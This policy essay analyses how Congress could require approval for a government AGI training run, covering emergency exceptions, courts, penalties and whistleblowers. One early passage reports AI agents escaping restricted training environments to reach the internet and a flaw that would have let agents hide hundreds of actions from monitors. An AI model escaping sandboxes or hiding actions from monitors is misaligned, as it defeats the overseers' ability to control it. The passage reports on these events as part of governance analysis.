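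The bank rescue of 2008 shows what Congress gives up when a plan can proceed without its approval. To spend the last $350 billion, the Treasury had to send Congress a plan, and Congress then had 15 calendar days to enact a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). When the Bush administration asked for the money in January 2009, the Senate rejected a disapproval resolution by 52 votes to 42. The House then voted 270 to 155 to disapprove, but the Treasury got the money because a joint resolution has to pass both chambers. If the law had required Congress to approve the plan, the House alone could have stopped it.

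A law that let a run proceed unless either chamber voted no would create a legislative veto, which is unconstitutional under *Chadha*. Approval by default therefore turns the requirement into a chance to object. It would be acceptable for minor cases, such as repeating an approved run with the same methods and no more computing, as long as larger or different runs still needed a yes vote.

### What a delay would cost

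AI companies stopped some of their own training several times in 2026. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic said that month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

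During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then strengthened those environments, partly by taking them offline. Earlier in the year, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

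These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for days or weeks and stay among the leaders. They are weaker evidence that a project could do the same while waiting for a vote in Congress, because the companies decided when to stop and could resume as soon as they were satisfied. A project waiting for Congress would not know whether it would ever get permission. The pauses also suggest a good use for a review period. The project could let outside testers attack the data centre while members considered the submission, and send Congress the results before the vote.

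Delay could also help China. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that the Trump administration sees AI development as a race against China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and by seven months on average. A 30-day delay would use up about a seventh of the average lead. A 90-day delay would use up more than 40 per cent of it, and about three-quarters of the shortest lead.

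The lead does not seem to have disappeared since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best openly released model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. This compares only published models in one field, and a secret Chinese project could be closer.

Repeated delays would be more dangerous than a single one. If each new American model started 90 days late and the Chinese ones did not, two delays would use up most of a seven-month lead. This would matter less if American companies kept training their own models, because a delay to the government's project would not hold them back. But if the project had taken over their chips and staff, as some of its supporters want, no other American developer could make up the lost time.

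The argument about China is therefore a good reason to reject a 90-day review that begins when the chips are ready, but a much weaker objection to a 30-day review that ends before then. It applies with more force to the Sanders–Casar bill, because that bill's pause has no fixed end. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would stop companies from training advanced systems until a new federal department had enough staff and had written its safety rules.

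Finishing sooner would also gain the United States little if China could steal the model. For example, the project might save 30 days by skipping the review, and Chinese spies might then copy the weights through a flaw that outside testers would have found.

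## Exceptions for emergencies

Even a fast-tracked vote could take 30 days, and some emergencies would be over by then. Suppose hackers are shutting down hospitals, and the Energy Department has a model that could stop them, but Congress has approved it only for testing. Without an exception, the president would have to let the attack continue or break the law. Many people would forgive the violation, which would make the next one easier to excuse.

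Emergency exceptions tend to grow because they are easier to use than the rule. A president has to persuade both chambers to get approval, but can invoke most emergency powers with only a signature. When the Supreme Court blocked Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

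Congress has written emergency rules into many laws. These four differ most in how long the president can act alone:

| Law | What starts it | Time limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | US forces enter hostilities | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw | The president must stop unless Congress has authorised the fighting |
| Arms Export Control Act | The president states that a sale cannot wait | None | The sale stands |
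| National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency | One year | He may renew it, any number of times |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | The attorney general finds facts that would justify a court order | Seven days | Surveillance stops unless a judge approves it |

### The 60-day clock for wars

Under the War Powers Resolution, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or where hostilities are clearly imminent. The 60-day limit starts when that report is submitted or due, whichever is earlier. The president can extend it by up to 30 days by certifying that the extra time is needed to withdraw the troops safely.

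Congress did not define "hostilities", and presidents have used the gap. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson 2026) describes two of their arguments. Barack Obama's administration argued that its air strikes on Libya were too limited and carried too little risk to count as hostilities. Other administrations treated each round of fighting as a separate event with its own 60-day limit. Joe Biden's did so for several years of strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

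The Trump administration has used versions of both. In September 2025, American forces began attacking boats that they said were carrying drugs. By the 60th day after Trump's first report, the strikes had killed 64 people, and a senior official said the strikes did not amount to hostilities, according to Roll Call (2025). A Justice Department lawyer had already told members of Congress that the administration would not seek an extension or their approval, the Daily Herald reported.

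The war with Iran was much harder to describe as minor. It began on 28 February 2026, and the Resolution's clock expired on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told a hearing that the clock "pauses or stops" in a ceasefire, according to PBS. But the US navy was still blockading Iran's ports, and on 19 April it had fired on an Iranian ship and seized it. Anderson finds Trump's claim hard to defend because the Resolution also covers situations where fighting is imminent.

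American forces struck Iran again on 7 July, and Trump sent Congress a new report, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). If that started a second 60-day clock, it ran out in early September. The conflict continued without authorisation, and officials mostly avoided calling it a war, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict'* (2026) described in October.

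On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to withdraw from the Iran war, the first time both chambers had done this under the 1973 War Powers Resolution, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). Trump ignored the measure, a concurrent resolution that almost certainly has no legal force after *Chadha*. The Senate rejected another one by 51 votes to 48 on 19 November (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

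The deadline still had some effect. Anderson argues that presidents adjust their operations to appear compliant. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, began voting against the war once the 60 days had passed. The deadline gave her a reason to do so that did not depend on her opinion of the war.

The Resolution also allows a fast vote on authorising force only if members introduce the measure at least 30 days before the clock runs out, a flaw that a drafter could easily copy by accident. Senate leaders cited this rule when they refused the fast procedure to Senator Lisa Murkowski, who wanted to authorise some of the fighting, with limits. An AI statute should allow a fast vote for as long as an emergency lasts.

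A 60-day exception would be far too long for training. In 60 days, the Energy Department's million chips could complete about 41 per cent of its training run of 5×10²⁷ operations. If each new piece of intelligence about China started a new 60-day period, three periods would be enough to finish the run with a month to spare. A statute should therefore limit the total time the president can use the exception in a year, however many emergencies he declares.

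### Emergency arms sales

The president must normally notify Congress 30 days before a major arms sale, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and a few other allies. Congress can use that time to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can skip the wait by stating that an emergency requires an immediate sale. He must send Congress a detailed justification, but nobody has to accept it before the sale goes ahead.

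In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used this waiver for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. One was an agreement to manufacture bomb components in Saudi Arabia, which is hard to present as a response to a sudden threat. Both chambers passed three resolutions to block some of the transfers, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026).

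Biden's administration used the emergency waiver for arms sales for Ukraine in 2022 and twice for Israel in December 2023, when the Stimson Center still called it "rarely used". Trump's administration used it in February 2025 for about $4 billion of munitions for Israel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale* (2025). It used the waiver again in March 2026, first for Israel and then for three Arab states. Estimates of the sales to the Arab states range from at least $16.5 billion, in Responsible Statecraft, to more than $23 billion, in Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress*.

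Iran was attacking those three states, so the emergency was real. But only one of about a dozen cases covered equipment ready for immediate export, according to the office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Meeks was criticising the sales, but Responsible Statecraft also found that the weapons often did not exist yet. An AI statute should therefore require evidence that the system would help during the emergency, which would rule out a model that the project has not trained.

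### National emergencies

Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared during the bank crisis of 1933. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Presidents must now announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless they renew it. But no law defines an emergency, and declaring one can give the president about 150 powers under other statutes, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

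Renewal has become routine. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and Trump renewed it 46 years later, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an article from early 2026, counted 48 emergencies. Most of them support economic sanctions, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. Still, a one-year limit does little to restrain a president who can extend it.

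Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes. In 2019 it passed a joint resolution to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto.

Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed reversing the default that year. Under his ARTICLE ONE Act, the president could have acted at once in a new emergency, but the emergency would have ended after 30 days unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A Senate committee endorsed the bill, but it did not become law, and members have since reintroduced the idea.

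That is the right default for an AGI project, but 30 days is too long. In that time, the Energy Department could complete about a fifth of its training run. An agency could use a finished model to search millions of intercepted messages, and Congress could not undo those searches by later refusing approval.

### Emergency surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a court order for wiretaps aimed at spies and terrorists inside the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can start a wiretap before getting an order if the facts would justify one. He must notify a judge of a special court at the time and apply for the order within seven days.

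If the judge refuses, the wiretap must stop. The government generally may not present what it collected as evidence, or use information about Americans in any other way without their consent. The main exception is for information that points to a threat of death or serious injury. Officials who misjudge an emergency therefore lose most of the benefit of the wiretap, which is not true of emergency action under the other three laws.

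Congress has lengthened even this exception, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Its use also rose sharply after the attacks of September 2001. John Ashcroft told the Senate in March 2003 that he had signed more than 170 emergency authorisations, over three times as many as previous attorneys general combined had signed in 23 years.

George W. Bush also bypassed the law. From October 2001, the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international communications without court orders. His officials later argued that the emergency procedure was too slow because the attorney general had to find that the facts justified a wiretap before it could begin. They also claimed that the president had constitutional authority to act without following the procedure.

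A judge could check the president's evidence for an emergency use of AI, and the president could not dismiss her as he could a member of an expert board. But she would be poorly placed to decide whether a model was safe. Courts have accepted secret hearings for wiretaps partly because a wiretap order resembles a search warrant, and permission to deploy a model does not. A statute would be safer if it set a short time limit on emergency use and left any extension to Congress.

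### Training is different from use

A large training run is a poor response to a sudden attack. If the Energy Department started its run on the day of an attack, the model would be ready 145 days later. Congress would have time to vote before the run was a quarter finished.

A finished model could help within hours, though it might need a little retraining, for example to recognise the attackers' software. The sample approval for the department's run allowed 5×10²⁵ operations for repairs, and the same amount should be enough for this. Even that much retraining could change the model considerably, so the project should repeat its main safety tests before anyone uses the retrained model.

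If a statute allowed emergency training, the project could pause the run when the allowed time ran out. Engineers regularly save a run's progress so they can resume after a hardware failure, and OpenAI resumed training after the September 2026 pause. The main downside would be that chips sat idle during the pause.

Sealing the weights would be less reliable. The project could encrypt the file and divide the key among several officials, so that no one could open it alone. But if they all worked for the president, he could order them to open it or replace them. Giving a share of the key to an officer of Congress might be unconstitutional under *Bowsher*. Sealing one copy also would not prove that nobody had kept another. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The project would therefore have to restrict copying from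 the first day.

If an unapproved run showed that a new training method worked, engineers would remember it, and their next approved run would benefit. Congress could partly remedy this by following the surveillance law and banning the use of anything traceable to the unapproved run, including code the model wrote and smaller models distilled from its answers. But the engineers would still know that the method worked, which is another reason to leave training out of the exception.

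### A broad clause and a narrow one

A broad emergency exception could be written in one sentence, such as "The President may waive this section if he determines that an emergency exists and that national security requires it." This clause has the same weaknesses as the arms-sale waiver and also lacks that waiver's requirement for a detailed justification.

A narrow clause could read:

1. The President may permit a covered deployment for up to seven days if he finds in writing that an attack on the United States is under way or likely to begin within seven days. He must also find that the system could greatly reduce the harm in that time, and that no system the government may already use could do so.
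2. The project must already have tested the system for the task. Only people named in the finding may use it, and only against that attack.
3. The project may use up to 5×10²⁵ operations to adapt the system, if it then repeats the main safety tests. This section permits no other training that needs approval.
4. The President must send the finding and the evidence to Congress within 24 hours, for every member to read.
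5. The permission ends after seven days even if the attack continues. Only a joint resolution may extend it. The President may not use this section for more than 21 days in any year.
6. When the permission ends, the project must remove the system from every place and network that Congress has not approved. Nobody may use its output except to keep repairs working or to prevent death or serious injury.

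The president has to sign personally because the energy secretary, if allowed to sign, would be judging his own project. The permission ends on a fixed date so that the president's lawyers can't prolong it by reinterpreting a word like "hostilities". They could still stretch the meaning of "attack", but the limit of 21 days a year would apply however they defined it.

Some members of Congress who want strict limits on presidents already accept emergency exceptions. The Iran resolution that failed in November would have let the president defend the country or its allies against an imminent attack, according to AzerNews' *US Senate rejects resolution to end military operations against Iran*.

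### Intelligence about a rival's system

Suppose it is November 2027. The Energy Department has finished its model, which Congress approved only for testing. Intelligence agencies report that China will deploy a better system within three weeks. The president wants to give the department's model to the armed forces and start a training run of 2×10²⁸ operations.

Under the broad clause, the president could do both that afternoon. The larger run would take 145 days even on four million chips, too long to help in time, but the clause doesn't require that it help. The emergency would also have no obvious end. China would still have its system a year later, and the president could cite it to justify later runs.

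Under the narrow clause he would have to ask Congress to approve both, because deploying a better system is not an attack. Congress can act quickly when its members are convinced. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, both chambers voted to authorise force against those responsible. While Congress considered his request, the project could keep testing the model and prepare to install it.

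The drawback of the narrow clause is that Congress might reject intelligence that turned out to be right. If China's system could cripple American defences in its first week, waiting for a vote could be disastrous. But the clause would let the president use the finished model against such an attack if the agencies had evidence that China planned to launch it within seven days.

Agencies can also be wrong about rivals. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. Under the broad clause, a similar mistake could exempt the project from approval for years.

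### A cyberattack the model could stop

Suppose that in the same month malicious software is spreading through hospitals and power companies. The models the government already uses have failed to stop it. In tests, the department's unapproved model found the flaw the attackers are exploiting and wrote a working patch.

Both clauses would let the president use the model that day, but the broad one would also let him keep it running after the hospitals had recovered. Intelligence agencies could use it to search intercepted messages for the hackers and then for other suspects, although Congress had never approved that use.

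Under the narrow clause, the finding might name 200 engineers and allow 10,000 chips. At the theoretical rate used earlier, those chips could produce about 240 billion tokens in seven days, which should be plenty for writing and checking repairs. Staff could carry copies of the infected programs into the building and carry the repairs out, so the model would never connect to an outside network. Carrying files by hand would be too slow if the attackers changed their software every few minutes, and the finding might then have to allow a connection to particular hospitals. Such a connection would be riskier, because engineers working in a hurry could repeat the mistakes that led to the break-ins during tests in 2026.

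Members would receive the evidence by the second day and have five more days to decide on an extension. If either chamber refused, the engineers would have to disconnect the model, but the hospitals could keep the repairs. The hardest case would be an attack that stopped Congress from meeting. The statute could allow one more seven-day period if a majority of either chamber could not assemble, provided it also let members meet away from the Capitol.

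## Who could enforce the requirement

Suppose the Energy Department starts its run of 5×10²⁷ operations on 1 June 2027 without a joint resolution, on the president's orders. The Justice Department normally enforces federal law, but it answers to the same president. Somebody else would have to go to court, or the people doing the work would have to refuse. They would have 145 days before the run finished on 24 October.

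### An injury and a right to sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The plaintiff also needs a right to sue, meaning a law that lets that person bring the claim. Congress can create a right to sue by statute, but it cannot create standing that way, because the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes between people with something at stake.

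*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows the difference. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and a statute let all of them sue. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to sue over the label. If an AI statute let "any person" sue over an unapproved run, a court would still ask how the run had harmed that person.

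Other plaintiffs have an injury but no right to sue. In 2025 the Trump administration withheld foreign aid that Congress had provided, and groups that expected the money sued. In August the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that they "lack a cause of action", or legal right to sue. The court held that they could not turn a claim that the administration had violated a statute into a constitutional claim. It also held that the Impoundment Control Act, a 1974 law on withholding money, barred them from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies.

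Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit amended its opinion in *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025) to delete that last holding, and the groups won a new injunction. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 26 September because it thought the government had made a strong enough case that the 1974 law ruled out the suit. The authority to spend about $4 billion expired four days later. An AI statute should therefore contain its own right to sue and state that no other law takes it away.

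The table assumes that a new statute lets any injured person sue.

| Plaintiff | Injury | Right to sue today | Likely result under the new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | Less influence | None | Dismissal |
| Member refused entry to the site | No access or information | Disputed | Uncertain, and winning brings only access |
| House or Senate, by vote | Lost power to refuse the run | Disputed | Uncertain |
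| Comptroller general | None of his own | Only over withheld money | Dismissal |
| State | Higher electricity bills | Disputed | Fair chance |
| Company that loses chips or power | Lost business | Disputed | Fair chance |
| Contractor ordered to take part | Lost contract or risk of prosecution | Disputed | Best chance |
| Employee dismissed for refusing | Lost job | Through an employment board | Job back, but the run continues |
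| Neighbour of the site | Noise or dirty air | Disputed | Fair chance |
| Other citizens | Fear of the system | None | Dismissal |

### Members of Congress

In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members of Congress challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items after signing them. The law expressly allowed members to sue. The Supreme Court dismissed their case anyway, because they complained of a "loss of political power, not loss of any private right".

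*Raines* left open the possibility that legislators could sue if their votes had been enough to defeat a measure that officials then treated as passed. Members who had voted down the Energy Department's run might try to use that exception. But the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), after the tied House vote on Kosovo. The court reasoned that Clinton had relied on other authority and had not claimed that the failed measure passed, and that Congress could still have passed a law to stop him. A president who started an unapproved run would probably also claim other authority.

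Some members have tried to get around *Raines* by relying on a right that a statute gives them personally. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from agencies, and Democrats used it to seek records about Trump's hotel in a federal building. The D.C. Circuit held in 2020 that withholding the information injured them. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the members dropped it. In 2023 the Court vacated the ruling, so it is no longer precedent.

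A newer case concerns immigration detention. Since 2020, Congress has barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its annual funding to keep lawmakers out of detention centres. In June 2025, the department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began requiring a week's notice for their visits. Twelve Democratic lawmakers sued after ICE turned them away. In *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025), Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that ICE had probably injured them in two ways, by denying them entry and by preventing them from seeing conditions inside.

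The department reissued the rule in January 2026 and said it would use only money from a different law to enforce the rule, according to The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026). Cobb blocked that version too, but Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Allow Lawmaker Surprise Visits at Detention Centers* reported that she declined to forbid future versions.

In May the appeals court left her order in force. But in a statement attached to the D.C. Circuit's *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026), Judge Neomi Rao, writing only for herself, said the members very likely lacked standing. She argued that oversight belongs to Congress as a whole and that a statute cannot turn it into a personal right. The court scheduled argument for 3 November, and The Dispute Index listed no decision as of its 15 November update.

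An AI statute could give every member a right to enter the data centre and read the run's logs. If Cobb's reasoning survives, a member whom guards turned away could sue. But a court would order only that the department let the member in. The member might then find proof of an unapproved run, which somebody else could use to stop it.

### The House, the Senate and the comptroller general

A whole chamber of Congress has a stronger claim to a right to sue than its individual members do. In 2015 the Supreme Court let Arizona's legislature sue, after both of its chambers had voted to do so, over a ballot measure that took away its power to draw congressional districts. The Court did not decide whether Congress could sue a president.

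The House sued in 2019, when Trump took money Congress had provided for other purposes and moved it to his border wall. In *US House v. Mnuchin* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that the House could sue over spending without an appropriation, because the Constitution lets each chamber refuse to provide money. The court said the House could not sue just because officials had misapplied a statute. Joe Biden then stopped building the wall, and in 2021 the Supreme Court vacated this ruling too.

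If another court followed *Mnuchin*, the House might lose a claim that the Energy Department had broken the ban, but win a claim that the department had spent money the House had refused. That is another reason to add a funding condition. The two chambers should also sue together if they can, because the Supreme Court held in a 2019 case from Virginia that one chamber could not by itself defend a power that belonged to the whole legislature. If the House sued alone, it could reply that an approval requirement lets each chamber stop a run by itself.

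A House majority can vote to sue at any time. In the next Senate, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate on a resolution to sue, so the statute should limit that debate. A chamber controlled by the president's party would probably not sue.

The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), may sue under the Impoundment Control Act when a president unlawfully withholds money. A comptroller general has done so once, in 1975, and the case ended when the government revived the programme, according to Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated*. In 2025 the GAO still called a lawsuit a "last resort", according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*.

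That power would not help here, because an unapproved run spends money that Congress has refused. A new power to sue would probably fail too. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that suing to enforce public law is an executive function, and *Bowsher* bars officials whom Congress can remove from performing executive functions. The comptroller general could still investigate. He already has to tell Congress when a president withholds money without reporting it, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, and a similar duty to report unapproved runs would give other plaintiffs evidence.

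### States, companies, staff and neighbours

Plaintiffs outside Congress can sue over ordinary harm. In 2023 Missouri had standing to challenge Biden's cancellation of student loans because a company the state had created would lose about $44 million a year in fees. A state might similarly establish standing by showing that the Energy Department's data centre had raised electricity prices. If the state's hospitals and universities used 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an increase of half a cent per kilowatt-hour would cost it $10 million a year.

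A plaintiff can rely on a harm other than the one that worries them most. In 1978 the Supreme Court let people near planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenge a cap on the industry's liability for accidents because warm water from the plants would damage nearby lakes, even though their main fear was a disaster. People near an AI data centre could rely on noise or exhaust from its gas turbines. A fear that the model might escape human control would probably be too speculative.

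The department would have a good argument against both the state and the neighbours. If a court stopped the run, the department could use the chips for other work, with as much power use and noise as before, so the court might decide that stopping the run would not remedy the injury. A company whose chips the government had taken for the run would not have this problem if it could get them back.

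Today these plaintiffs would also have to show that they were among the people the law was meant to protect. In July 2019 the Supreme Court let Trump spend military money on the border wall while a lawsuit over the spending continued, because the environmental group that had sued probably had no right to enforce the spending limit. Congress can remove this obstacle by letting "any person" sue, as it did in the Endangered Species Act. In 1997 the Court let ranchers use that act to argue that the government was keeping too much water for fish.

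A contractor ordered to work on an unapproved training run would be the best plaintiff. If the statute made it a crime to help with such a run, the company would have to choose between risking prosecution by a later administration and losing its contract. A ruling that the run was illegal would settle what it had to do. Congress cannot create an injury merely by letting someone sue, but it can put a company in this position by imposing a duty with a penalty.

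Federal employees would face the same choice, but they usually have to appeal a dismissal to an employment board before going to court. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the board's members too.

### Secret runs

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four, because they had not shown that interception was "certainly impending". They could not show this because the government kept its targets secret. Someone who suspected that an agency was using an unapproved model to read their messages would have the same difficulty.

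Even a plaintiff who gets past that stage may lose access to the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep information out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in a 1953 case in which widows of men killed in a bomber crash sought the accident report. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. When it became public decades later, it contained much more about poor maintenance than about secret equipment.

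Congress could require judges to read classified evidence in private instead of dismissing the case, but it would have to say so clearly. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a similar procedure in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did not displace the state secrets privilege, because Congress had not said so. The president might still claim a constitutional power to withhold the evidence.

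A case that depended on public facts would be safer. Anyone can check whether Congress has enacted a joint resolution. If the department refused to say what its chips were doing, the statute could let a judge presume that a very large site running at full power for a week was carrying out a covered run. The department could rebut that presumption with records the judge read in private.

### Getting a ruling before the run ends

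The next table compares the Energy Department's 145-day run with how long past cases took, counting from the day each plaintiff sued, except in the steel case, where the count starts at the seizure.

| Ruling | Days | Share of the run finished |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary order for Anthropic in California, 2026 | 17 | 12% |
| Supreme Court on Truman's seizure of the steel mills, 1952 | 55 | 38% |
| First order in the detention-centre case, 2025 | 140 | 97% |
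| Final judgment for Anthropic in California, 2026 | 171 | All |
| Supreme Court in *Raines*, 1997 | 175 | All |

*Raines* took longer than the run would, even though the law in that case provided for a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The detention-centre case was slower. Almost a year after the members sued, Cobb put it on hold during the appeal (Foretek, 2026, *Judge Stays ICE Oversight Visit Case Pending Appeal*). Only a temporary order would come soon enough to stop most of a run.

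Courts do not always grant temporary relief. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit denied it to Anthropic in the second of two lawsuits arising from the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The judges thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But MeriTalk reported that they gave more weight to the risk of "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war.

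A judge might weigh an AGI project's benefits against the harm of skipping approval and let an unapproved run continue. In TVA v. Hill, the snail darter case, however, the Supreme Court refused to weigh a dam's benefits against the survival of an endangered fish, because Congress had already decided which mattered more. An AI statute should likewise require courts to stop an unapproved run, whether or not they think stopping it is wise.

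Once a training run was over, a court could no longer stop it and might dismiss the case as moot, meaning nothing remained to decide. The comptroller general's 1975 suit and the border-wall case both ended that way. Congress could prevent the case from becoming moot by making it illegal to keep or use the weights from an unapproved run. A court could then order the project to delete them, although copies might survive.

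### Penalties and pardons

O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for federal employees who wilfully break the ban and for vendors who wilfully help them. These penalties would supplement the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has provided. A wilful violation of that act can bring two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, but nobody is publicly known to have been convicted of one.

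In 2014 the Obama administration traded five Taliban prisoners for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. The GAO found that the Pentagon had also violated the Antideficiency Act by spending nearly $1 million on the transfer. The Pentagon disagreed, and prosecutors charged no one.

Officials who started a run would probably have a written opinion from the Justice Department calling it lawful, which would make it hard to prove that they had broken the law wilfully. The same department would decide whether to prosecute. After a 2024 law banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, Trump ordered the department not to enforce the ban. The attorney general then told companies that the government was giving up its claims against them.

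A later administration might prosecute officials whom the current one would not. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so officials who started an unapproved run in June 2027 would remain at risk until at least June 2032, more than three years after the next president takes office. Trump could pardon them before he left. A president can pardon people who have not yet been charged, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon, but not for crimes they have yet to commit. Presidents can also pardon companies, as Trump did in 2025 for the company behind BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

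The president would have little to fear from prosecution. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. His subordinates do not share that immunity, but he could promise them pardons.

Congress could let people injured by an unapproved training run sue the contractors for damages. A pardon could not cancel those damages, because they would be owed to private people. A contractor can often defend itself by showing that it followed the government's instructions, but only if the government had the legal power to give those instructions. Companies would therefore have a reason to check for a joint resolution approving the run, whatever the president promised.

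### Staff who report a run

An employee could report an unapproved run as a violation of law without proving that the model was dangerous. Federal whistleblower statutes already protect such reports, but the procedure can be slow for classified work.

In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint that Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate Biden. An inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it 44 days after it was filed. In that time the Energy Department would finish 30 per cent of its training run. To avoid such a delay, the statute should let staff take complaints straight to the intelligence committees or to Congress's own research office.

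The statute should also punish retaliation, including revoking a security clearance, since an engineer could not keep working on the project without one. This would be hard to enforce because *Egan* makes judges reluctant to review clearance decisions.

Financial rewards might encourage people to report contractors that violate the requirement. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has knowingly cheated the government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such a person has standing because Congress has assigned them part of the government's claim. But a department that had ordered the training run could hardly claim that the contractor had deceived it. The Justice Department can also ask a judge to dismiss these suits, and in 2024 a federal judge in Florida held them unconstitutional.

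### Companies that refuse

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows what a company risks by refusing the government. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

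Anthropic still refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a possible home for an AGI project, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Over 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic forecast that the full penalties would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, but the court blocked the penalties within a month.

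In August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a broader statute (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority reasoned that training a model to refuse some tasks can count as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson objected that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

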